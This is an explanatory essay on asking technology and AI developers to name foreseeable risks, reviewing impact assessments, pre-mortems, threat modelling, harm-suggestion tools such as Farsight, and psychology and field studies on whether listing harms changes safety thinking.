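# Asking Technology Developers to Name Foreseeable Risks, and Whether It Changes Their Safety Thinking

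## What developers are asked, and what would count as a change

Risk elicitation is any procedure that asks people to state how their own work could cause harm. A research funder practises it by making applicants write a page on the dangers of a proposed material. So does a software manager who has the team spend an afternoon imagining how its product might hurt somebody. The answers concern foreseeable risks, meaning harms that a competent developer could anticipate with reasonable effort before they happen. (The legal phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is a close relative with a history of its own.)

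People who ask developers to name foreseeable risks usually want more than a list. They want to change developers' safety thinking, meaning what developers notice, believe and feel responsible for about the harms of their work, and eventually to get a safer product. Because developers nearly always produce a list, the people asking can easily conclude too early that they have succeeded. To judge the evidence, readers need to know something about the questions developers are asked and be clear about what would count as a change.

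### Who asks, and when

Funders ask earliest, before the work begins. The US National Science Foundation makes "broader impacts" one of its two criteria for judging an application. But Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders' wording tends to be about public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention dangers. They describe one exception, in which a British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, had nanoscience applicants list possible environmental, health and societal impacts along with any ethical concerns. Research ethics committees also ask early and can withhold approval, but they focus mostly on the people who take part in a study, and much less on how the results are later used.

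Conferences ask about consequences after the research is over, but asking can still change what gets published if somebody reads the answers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, told authors to add a broader impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society. The organisers did not reject papers on the statement alone, but reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference turned down four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or drop a problematic data set.

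Employers can ask developers about risks at any stage, and more than once. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, its internal rulebook, requires teams to assess a system's impact early, typically while they are still defining the product, and to get reviewers' approval before development starts. Teams must revisit the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. The form, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), has a space for the reviewers' names. Beyond any approvals the team's own organisation requires, the minimum at sign-off is for a manager to verify that the form is complete, which is easier than verifying that the team named the right harms.

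More recently, regulators have also begun asking developers about risks. The European Union's AI Act requires risk and impact assessments, which *ECHO* (2025) places within a wider shift from reacting to harms towards anticipating them. According to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), the Act ties the documentation to a specific use of a system, which a developer can describe by its purpose, the organisation deploying it, the people subject to it, the technical capability and the sector. A face-recognition model would then need separate assessments for opening office doors and for identifying shoplifters in a crowd.

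### The forms of asking

The simplest way to ask developers about risks is with an open question. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asks teams at the start of a project to describe any risks or harms that could arise from the model or task. This takes almost no effort, but the answers depend entirely on which risks the writer thinks of. The other methods add examples, categories or steps to help people think of risks they would otherwise miss. The playbook does this too, with a catalogue of harms under five headings that ranges from stereotyping to environmental damage.

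An impact assessment is a structured questionnaire about who a planned system could affect and how. The idea came from environmental policy, where a builder has to study a dam's effects before building it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the versions for AI range from open-ended questionnaires to graded scorecards. A risk register is a table with a row for each risk, usually with columns for how likely and how serious it is, what the team will do about it, and who is responsible. The last column matters because someone can answer an open-ended question about a risk without making anyone responsible for acting on it.

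In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in a two-page article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every cause they can think of, especially those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason, and they keep going around until all the reasons have been read. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein stresses that participants explain a failure they assume has happened, whereas people in an ordinary critique session are asked what might go wrong.

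Threat modelling comes from computer security, where engineers list what an attacker could do to a system and what would stop it. Fifteen practitioners reduced it to four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the response was good enough. Most impact statements stop before the last two questions. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit adapts the method in Harms Modeling, which looks beyond attacks to injuries, denial of important services, human rights infringements, and damage to democratic and social structures.

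Card decks and games serve a similar purpose. Players of Judgment Call, from the same toolkit, write product reviews in the voice of someone the technology affects. In Moral Agent, one of several games that *Playing The Ethics Card* (2022) describes, each player secretly represents a moral value and has to work it into a design while guessing what the others represent. The Envisioning Cards prompt designers to consider stakeholders, long time spans, human values and what would happen if everyone adopted the product. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) rates them cheap to use but hard to scale to large groups or complex systems. In *The Moral-IT Deck*, Urquhart and Craigon (2020) argue that cards suit this kind of discussion because people can point at them, sort them and rank them. Their deck includes blank cards for concerns they had not thought of. Printed cards go out of date,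 however, and have limited room for nuance.

The newest tools use AI to suggest the harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is built for people writing prompts for language models and runs beside the prompt as they work. It compares the prompt with news reports in a database of AI incidents and displays the closest matches. A language model then proposes uses, the people each use would affect, and the harms they might suffer, all of which the user can edit. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two similar tools: AHA!, which generates examples of harm for particular stakeholders, and ExploreGen, which generates possible uses and sorts them by the AI Act's risk categories. The length of the final list is little guide to the developer's own thinking with such tools, because the developer may have only clicked a button. The harms a person can name afterward without the tool are more informative,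 and Wang and colleagues measured those as well.

### One product, three answers

Suppose a small company is building a tool for employers who receive thousands of job applications. The model reads each CV, scores the applicant from 0 to 100, and shows recruiters the highest-scoring applicants first. The developers trained it on five years of one client's hiring decisions.

Asked an open question, a developer writes that the model may reflect biases in historical data and that applicants' privacy is important. Both points are true, but nobody could act on them. The answer is also roughly what one would expect, since Wang and colleagues report that, in earlier research, conference authors' statements converged on bias and privacy.

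The same developer and three colleagues follow the steps in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022). They start with the system's purpose, asking who will use it, how those people do the job today, and what would improve. Recruiters currently skim CVs, and the tool should help them find good candidates faster. Next the team brainstorms uses, even outlandish ones, and sorts them. Ranking CVs for recruiters to read is an intended use. Automatically rejecting everyone who scores below 60 is a use the team never designed or tested for, though a busy client would obviously try it. An applicant who hides flattering keywords in white text is misusing the system. Microsoft treats any use that could affect someone's access to employment as sensitive, so a team there would have to report the project to a central office.

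The screening team next identifies stakeholders, using the guide's prompts for people who operate the system, people it evaluates, people who oversee it, bystanders, communities and several others. In the guide's worked example, a tool for allocating hospital beds, emergency patients are separated from scheduled ones because the predictions are less accurate for emergencies. The screening team likewise splits "applicants" into those with unbroken careers and those with gaps, such as parents and people who have been ill. They then consider harms to each stakeholder in turn. Under fitness for purpose, they realise that their training data records whom the client hired, but not who turned out to be good at the job. Under human oversight, somebody remarks that recruiters will stop reading below the first screen, so a low score amounts to a rejection even though no rule makes it one. The team's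 first answer mentioned "bias", but they can now describe how a mother of two with a four-year career gap would lose an interview, and where in the design they could intervene.

In a pre-mortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that the product has failed a year after launch, and each person writes down why. One person might write that sales promised a hospital a tool trained only on warehouse jobs. Another might write that a rejected applicant sued and nobody could explain her score, because the only engineer who understood the training data had left. A third might admit that the accuracy figure in the pitch came from a test set that overlapped with the training set, and that several people knew.

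Those answers concern the company as much as the product, and people had already thought of some of them. But asking why a project "failed" can miss harm to outsiders. The successes Klein reports involve software too slow for laptops in the field and a business case that would have missed a review date; none involves harm to an outsider. The screening tool could turn away good applicants for a decade and make money throughout, and participants in a pre-mortem about the project's failure might never mention it. A leader who wants to hear about harm has to describe a different outcome, for instance that the tool sold well and a newspaper has just reported what it did to people with career gaps.

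### Five levels of effect

The stepwise answer looks better than the open one, and a researcher could count the extra harms it names and report a success. But the applicant with the career gap is no better off yet. Several separate changes would have to follow the list before she got an interview, and a study can measure any one of them.

| Level | What it would look like at the screening company |
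|---|---|
| More risks named | The team lists nine harms where a similar team without the exercise lists four |
| Changed risk perception | Members judge wrongful rejection to be likelier, or more serious, than they otherwise would |
| Changed intention | They plan to test scores for applicants with career gaps before launch |
| Design change | They retrain the model or alter the recruiter's screen, and would not have done so without the exercise |
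| Less harm | Fewer good applicants lose an interview because of the tool |

Each step can fail for its own reasons. Developers can name risks they don't believe in. A developer with ten rows to fill can list harms she thinks are absurd, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a team that completed its assessment forms retrospectively, only to show clients that it complied. Writing the list could even make people worry less. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a statement that omits or underestimates risks can create a false sense of security.

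A developer may also believe a risk is real without planning to act on it. They may be quite sure that the tool will reject good people but think this is the client's problem. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), on developers of AI agents, distinguishes awareness of a risk, motivation to act on it, and ability to do so. Presumably, many sincere plans fail because developers lack the ability to carry them out. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, describe a practitioner who finds a documentation method easy during a research session but then cannot persuade a manager to allow time for it in ordinary work.

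Finally, a design change can fail to reduce harm. The company might delete names and gender from the CVs, but the model might still infer gender from sports clubs and career gaps. Or the fix might work, but recruiters who hear that the company has tested the tool for bias might trust the scores more and read even fewer of the lowest-ranked applications.

One level can change without the others. A reviewer who refuses to approve the product until automatic rejection is removed can force a design change on developers who think the exercise is silly. So a study that finds no change in developers' beliefs doesn't show whether a compulsory assessment that someone checks would change their products.

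The table leaves out much of the published work on these tools. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications evaluating 27 tools for responsible AI development, and most dealt with usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool. Four directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal relationship between using a tool and the outcome its makers wanted in a given setting.

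### Safety culture

Some obstacles to changing a product after a risk has been named don't come from any single developer. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. In 1991 the group defined it, in essence, as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make safety an overriding priority and ensure each safety issue gets the attention it deserves. Aviation, the oil industry and hospitals later adopted the idea.

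Adding up individual opinions won't measure a group's safety thinking. Ten people at the screening company may each worry about wrongful rejections but keep quiet because each assumes the launch date is fixed. Klein, who blames many project failures on people's reluctance to voice reservations during planning, designed the pre-mortem for this kind of silence. One session may not change the habit of keeping quiet, though. A better test is whether an engineer who notices something odd in the scores some weeks later will raise it when no exercise is scheduled and doing so would delay a release.

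### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

Asking developers whether an exercise changed them is easier than observing them for a year, so much of the evidence is self-report, meaning what participants say about their own beliefs or behaviour. Self-report bias is the gap between these accounts and the truth. People forget, describe their motives as better than they were, and like to appear conscientious, which is a particular problem when the topic is whether they care about harming others.

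A related problem is demand effects, in which participants work out what the researcher hopes to find and supply it, often to be helpful. The psychologist Martin Orne drew attention to this in 1962, under the name "demand characteristics". Someone who has just attended a two-hour workshop on harm can tell which answer the organiser wants when a form asks whether they will now think more about harm. Recruitment is another problem. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer to try responsible-AI tools often already cared about the subject, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how an indifferent colleague would react.

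Many evaluations compare the same people before and after the exercise. Say the screening team rates the seriousness of wrongful rejection at 4 out of 7 on Monday, does the exercise, and rates it at 5 on Friday. The rise might come from the exercise or from a news story on Wednesday about biased hiring software. If managers picked the team because its first score was unusually low, the second would probably have been higher anyway, since an extreme score is partly luck. Monday's questionnaire might also have raised the score, because asking people to think about how their product could harm applicants is itself a small risk elicitation.

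A control group deals with most of this. Researchers randomly assign similar teams to either the harm exercise or an equally long session on something else, such as writing clearer documentation, and give everyone both questionnaires. If the control teams go from 4 to 4.7, the exercise accounts for about 0.3 of the other teams' one-point rise. Demand effects can remain, because the control teams have less idea which answer the researcher wants. To avoid that problem, researchers have to look at what the developers go on to build.

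## Psychology experiments on listing what could go wrong

Psychologists were asking people to list possible failures long before AI conferences did. They were studying judgement in general, so they asked about cars that won't start, upcoming exams and causes of death. Most participants were students, but the experiments have the advantage of random assignment, which is rare in research on working developers. The psychologists also proposed specific reasons why writing a list might make something seem more dangerous, and others why it might make it seem less so.

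### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, used one for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the ignition and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. The 93 people who saw the whole tree put about 8% under "all other problems". Another 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's estimates, the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", which now included those three causes, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

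The same could happen with any harm form that has headings. A developer who has filled in five headings will probably feel she has covered the subject, and may never consider a sixth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it was split in two, while adding detail to the tree made little difference. So a form that divides privacy into "leaks" and "surveillance" but keeps unfair rejection under one heading could lead the CV-screening team to give privacy more weight, whatever its product does.

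People overlook some kinds of generative AI failure too. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US about a fictional chatbot. Their 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and many were based on reported incidents. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes and gets one that includes a cereal containing nuts. The survey either asked participants to imagine a failure or showed them one. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that came from developers' earlier decisions, such as how they collected the data. Once participants had a particular situation in mind, they named a wide variety of risks, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. Engineers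 would presumably spot data problems more often than the public would, but the flaw in the screening team's training data was of this kind.

### Unpacking a vague risk

The result with split branches fits a more general account of probability judgement, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). On this account people judge descriptions of events, so they can give the same event two different probabilities when they read two descriptions of it. Someone comparing two possibilities, A and B, weighs the evidence that comes to mind for each, which Tversky and Koehler call its support, s:

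P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event more likely when someone names its parts separately than when they are given only a broad description, because that description doesn't bring all the parts to mind.

Suppose a manager asks a developer how likely it is that the screening tool will seriously harm an applicant in its first year. She gives "harm" a support of 2 and "no harm" a support of 6, so she answers 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. The manager then asks about harm from unfair scores, leaked CVs or anything else. These have supports of 2, 1 and 1, totalling 4, so her answer rises to 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, although she has learned nothing new about the tool. Next, the manager asks her to list ways things could go well, such as recruiters catching the bad scores or an audit finding the problem before launch. If that raises the support for "no harm" from 6 to 10, her answer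 falls to 4/14, or 29%. A developer who fills in a risk register, including the responses to each risk, unpacks both sides and could end up more or less worried.

Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death. On average, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death has a natural cause at 58%, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the same pattern in doctors. They described a patient with abdominal pain and listed two diagnoses along with "none of the above", which the doctors gave a probability of about 50%. Other doctors saw the same case with three more diagnoses named, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%.

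But unpacking a category can also make it seem less likely, apparently because the examples are weak. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people judged death from disease less likely when the question mentioned untypical examples, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, before "any other disease". A developer who adds far-fetched harms to a list may therefore end up less worried than one who lists only the plausible ones. More worry isn't always an improvement either, because the manager's wording of the question doesn't change the probability of harm.

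### Running out of examples

An experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues (1991) suggests another way a long list could reassure people. They asked participants to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Those who had to find 12 rated themselves as less assertive. Schwarz thought this was because 12 examples are hard to find, and people take the difficulty as a sign that they can't be very assertive, which is known as the ease-of-retrieval effect. An engineer asked to list ten harms might likewise get stuck after the fourth and conclude that the product must be fairly safe.

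*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 582 effects from 142 papers on this finding. Where researchers had followed the original design closely, the average correlation was 0.25, or a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, could account for up to a third of this effect. The effect was weaker among people who already held firm views, as most developers probably do about their own product.

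Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies replication, thinks publication bias accounts for nearly all of the ease-of-retrieval effect. In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), he reanalysed the same data, gave larger studies more weight, and got an average effect of practically zero. He then collected 128 published tests and found that 83% had significant results, although he estimated that experiments with so little statistical power should have produced them about 8% of the time. The size of such corrections depends heavily on the method, but direct replications also support his conclusion. The assertiveness experiment failed to replicate in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people and, Schimmack reports, in a preregistered attempt by Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*. Anyone designing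 a form that asks developers to list possible harms can probably ignore how difficult the listing feels, taken on its own.

The evidence from the experiment closest to risk elicitation is even weaker. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either 3 or 12 ways they could fail an upcoming exam, and those who listed 12 were more optimistic about the result. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to reproduce the study's effects in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and could not. Schimmack adds that Sanna later retracted eight articles, including one on ease of retrieval that was under suspicion of fraud.

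However, a similar pattern appears among people who build software. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, Jørgensen randomly assigned professionals to do less or more risk identification. Developers in three countries then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely they were to succeed. Norwegian project managers instead judged the prospects of next year's conference.

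| Participants | Mean risks listed (less / more) | Median hours estimated (less / more) | Median chance of success (less / more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | – | 55% / 70% |

Each of these results is weak on its own. The strongest, for the Polish developers' confidence, has a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and the others range from 0.09 to 0.3. But all the effects are in the same direction, and combining the four p-values for confidence with a standard formula gives about 0.02. The extra optimism was probably mistaken, because four companies that had earlier built essentially the system the Polish developers were estimating took a median of about 700 hours.

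Developers wrote down the worst risks first, which may be why looking for risks made them more optimistic. In the Polish group that listed more, developers rated 15 of their 25 first risks as highly severe but only 3 of their last ones, and ending on a mild risk may affect the overall impression. Thinking about risks may also make people feel more in control. In all three countries, more developers in the longer-list group rated themselves good or very good at building such a system.

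This finding has limits. In Vietnam and Poland, the longer-list group also thought back over past projects and used a short checklist, so the number of risks they listed may not have caused the effect. Jørgensen chose simple systems in which extra thought was unlikely to uncover anything important, and he doesn't recommend that teams spend less time on risks. A team building something unfamiliar could easily find a serious problem as late as the seventh risk it lists. The developers were also worrying about late delivery and unhappy clients, which are quite different from harm to a stranger.

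### Imagining that it has already failed

A pre-mortem relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people produce about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they treat it as certain. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past or the future.

Advocates of pre-mortems often misstate what this number measures. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues never assessed whether the extra reasons were any good, yet Klein's 2007 article describes a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons *correctly*. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) makes much the same claim to machine-learning designers. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may just have added three bad ones.

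Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem in a controlled experiment with 178 university students. The students, divided among five conditions, evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Support theory would predict some recovery, because solutions unpack the ways the plan could succeed. The recovery is reasonable if the solutions are real, but a team can also regain confidence from solutions that nobody will implement.

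The initial drop in confidence also appeared in a smaller experiment. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to handle a security breach by making everyone change their passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups rather than alone made no detectable difference, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

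Nobody knew whether the plan would have worked in either case, so lower confidence might have been more accurate or merely more pessimistic. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), as Collins describes it, used a plan from a real project to add a new fuse to a torpedo, and the researchers knew what had gone wrong with it. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find risks in the plan. A panel of senior academics scored the answers blind. Teams trained in the pre-mortem named more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams trained in brainstorming, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were better at finding the rare, serious problems that the original project had missed. This is the best evidence in favour of the method, although 101 people make only about 20 teams, and the teams changed the plan only on paper, without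 the expense of carrying out the changes.

When people can act on what they have imagined, the results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Participants listed at least two reasons for an outcome and then had a chance to improve their result, for instance by doing more research or updating a prediction. Most were paid according to how well they did. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but they did no more to improve their results. They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. At the screening company, the team would mostly list causes such as careless clients and unlucky timing, and very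 little about its own training data.

Real teams can also identify a problem without fixing it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. Early on, each team ran a pre-mortem, listing on average 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. A main worry was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams then simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so teams might have simplified even less without the exercise. Users of the method tend to view it more favorably. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and credits the technique with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. But identifying risks is only the first level of effect, and the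 game developers also did that readily.

### Does being asked change what people do?

Some researchers have tested whether asking people if they will do something makes them more likely to do it, which is called the question-behaviour effect. In 1984 Greenwald and colleagues phoned students shortly before the US presidential election and asked some of them whether they expected to vote. About 87% of those students voted, compared with 62% of those who weren't asked. The sample was small, and when Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) repeated the experiment with more than a thousand voters, they found no increase in turnout.

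Meta-analyses suggest that asking people about a behaviour has a small effect on whether they do it. Wood and colleagues (2016) pooled 116 tests of questions about intentions or predictions and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) included only randomised trials about health, 41 in all, and found an effect of 0.09, with signs of publication bias. Most of these questions concerned a single familiar act, such as voting or giving blood. Asking a developer "Will you test the scores of applicants with career gaps before launch?" is much closer to what the researchers studied than asking "How could your model cause harm?", which doesn't mention a specific act.

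Moral licensing, the idea that people who have just done something good or reminded themselves that they are good feel entitled to behave a bit worse, would work in the other direction. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had 46 students write a short story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then gave them the chance to donate to charity. Students who had used flattering words such as "kind" offered about $1, and those who had used neutral words offered about $2.70. If this applies to developers, writing a careful page about potential harms could make them feel that they have done their duty to the public, and they would then test less carefully.

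Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce Sachdeva's findings, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. A year later, Blanken's meta-analysis of 91 studies still found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected that literature for publication bias and got either 0.18 or slightly below zero, depending on the method. Licensing is a popular explanation for why teams fill in ethics forms and change nothing, but these experiments don't provide much support for it, and such teams may just be short of time.

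### Opposing predictions for developers

Suppose the screening company tells half its teams to list three harms and the other half to list ten. If unpacking has the stronger effect, the teams listing ten should be more worried, as long as the extra harms are believable. If the difficulty of listing ten or the mildness of the last few matters more, they should be less worried, and Jørgensen's experiments suggest they might also promise an earlier launch. The fault-tree results imply that both groups will underestimate the risk of harms missing from their lists. Asking teams what they will do might lead to slightly more testing than asking what could go wrong, while licensing, if it is real, would lead to less.

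The company could separate two of these explanations by giving some teams a finished list of ten harms. These teams would not be reassured by having trouble thinking of harms, but the list would still break the vague risk into specific ones. Tools that generate harms with AI do something similar, which is one reason to expect their effects to differ from those of a blank form.

Experiments on students judging hypothetical cases can't establish whether listing risks changes how developers think about safety. A student who loses confidence in a flu plan gives up nothing, whereas an engineer who loses confidence in her own product may have to delay a launch, contradict a manager or throw away months of work. Engineers also have knowledge that students lack, and discovering a serious harm while listing risks could matter far more than the wording of the question. Still, professionals can also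 make biased judgements, and those biases can be reduced. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. But that training didn't involve listing risks, and the officials had no product to defend.

Most of these experiments also measured confidence within minutes of the exercise, but a developer may make the important decision months after writing an impact assessment. Many of the imagined failures, such as not passing an exam, would have hurt the people imagining them, so they had good reason to take those failures seriously. The screening team would instead have to worry about applicants it will never meet.

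## Trials of harm-naming exercises for AI products

In recent years, researchers have tested harm-naming exercises on people who build AI products or are learning to. Participants think about harm to users and strangers, which the psychology experiments mostly left out, and some work on their own projects. But the trials are small, and in most of them researchers tested a tool they had designed. They usually counted the harms people named, which is only the first of the five levels of effect.

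### What people can name once the tool is gone

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees who had written prompts for language models. Half were software engineers, nine were product managers, and most of the others were linguists or AI researchers. On average they rated their knowledge of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5, and many said they had never tried to imagine the harms of an AI feature before, so the tool had a lot of room to help.

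Each participant worked one-on-one with a researcher, usually over a video call. At every step, the participant received a description of an AI feature and the prompt behind it, then wrote down who might be harmed and how. The researchers asked for as many harms as possible, and also for the most likely and most severe ones.

| Step | AI feature | Help | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes |
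| 2 | Toxicity classifier | The assigned tool | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people only) | Maths tutor | A different tool | 25 minutes |

Fourteen people used Farsight in step 2, 14 used a reduced version called Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide. Farsight Lite has a warning symbol and a sidebar that shows related news reports and some AI-generated uses and harms. The full version adds a tree diagram in which users click on their product to generate possible uses, on a use to generate the people it would affect, and on a person to generate harms. They can edit or delete anything they see. The guide was an online document that combined Microsoft's Harms Modeling with a list of 20 categories of harm. Participants using either version of Farsight could export the harms the AI generated, but had to pick out the ones they agreed with and would report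 to colleagues.

The main result comes from comparing steps 1 and 3, when nobody had any help. Summarising emails and summarising articles are similar enough for the counts to be comparable, but different enough that people couldn't just repeat their first list. Participants who used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in step 3 than in step 1. Those who used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who used the guide named 0.14 fewer. Both increases were statistically significant and exceeded 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect.

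Participants had no button to click in step 3, so they must have learned something in step 2. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the guide's users also did both unaided tasks and didn't improve.

The guide's users are an imperfect control group, however. Three of them named noticeably fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired them out. If so, a group given an easy task in step 2 might have improved a little through practice alone. The random assignment also had to fit people's schedules, so everyone with the guide had signed up for a 90-minute session, while half of the Farsight users came for 60 minutes. The researchers tested each group's change against zero instead of against the other groups' changes, so the size of Farsight's advantage over the guide is less certain than the p-values might suggest.

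Wang and colleagues conclude that the full version is more effective than Lite on every measure, and they attribute this to the control it gives users. But the number of harms people named in the unaided task increased slightly more among Lite's users. With 14 people in each group, the difference is probably noise, so the trial gives little reason to think that building a tree of harms teaches people to name more of them than reading a sidebar does. Building the tree may have taught people to look for harms in different places.

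### From what breaks to who gets hurt

Transcripts of participants thinking aloud show that most began step 1 by considering ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage. In step 3, more of them began by considering how a person might use it, such as a student having the summariser do an assignment. All three tools produced this shift, Farsight the most and the guide the least. The full version of Farsight also had the largest effect on whether people considered bystanders, who never use the product, and cascading harms, where one harm leads to another.

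Wang and colleagues think surprise was partly responsible. Farsight sometimes suggested that HR departments might use the toxicity classifier to screen job applicants. Participants hadn't expected this and had to work out how it would happen. Some pictured HR staff running the classifier on applicants' social media posts, and others could only imagine cover letters. One then realised that a classifier that misjudged minority applicants would damage the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Another participant combined two suggested uses, one by online moderators and one by hate groups, and concluded that moderators might get death threats from the groups whose posts they removed.

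Starting from people was also what took the CV-screening team from a vague remark about bias to the applicants with career gaps.

Still, the way the researchers coded the transcripts somewhat favours Farsight. They looked for habits such as considering high-stakes uses, misuses and indirect stakeholders. Farsight sorts uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse, and its tree runs from uses to stakeholders to harms, so a participant who had only memorised its headings would score well. Learning good headings is useful, and some participants said they would keep using Farsight's. But that is a smaller change than coming to care about bystanders, and a ten-minute task can't show which of these changes occurred.

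### People name the harms on the form

The classroom study in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* suggests how closely people follow the headings they are given. In a single 80-minute class in March 2023, researchers randomly assigned 38 students from a course on the social and ethical implications of AI to teams of three or four. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team filled in one of three real impact assessments, from Microsoft, the Canadian Treasury Board or the US CIO Council, a body of federal technology officials. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed a version that conducts first-round job interviews. Before and after the exercise, each student listed the three issues they thought the developers should address most carefully.

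Five students listed stereotyping afterwards but not before, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which mentions it. Several students who had used the US form became worried about the chatbot's effect on children. That form was the only one with a question about people under 18.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from crowdworkers and a language model. The researchers' tool makes a grid of the people a system could affect and the ways it could go wrong. In a hiring scenario, one cell might contain an applicant whom the system wrongly judges unqualified. For each cell, the tool writes a short second-person story that breaks off at "you may be harmed because", and crowdworkers and GPT-3, an early large language model, complete the sentence. When the researchers changed the ending to mention financial strain, the completions described significantly more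 harms involving lost money and opportunities. In the two scenarios about detecting toxic language, stories about missed toxic messages prompted more answers about harms such as stereotyping, while stories about false accusations prompted more about harms such as losing a job.

So whoever writes the form largely decides which harms developers will bring up. People in the fault-tree experiments failed to notice missing branches, and people in these trials readily adopted the harms they were shown. A student who had used the Canadian form complained that none of its questions made the team think about which groups the model might harm disproportionately. The CV-screening team could have completed that form carefully without ever thinking of applicants with career gaps.

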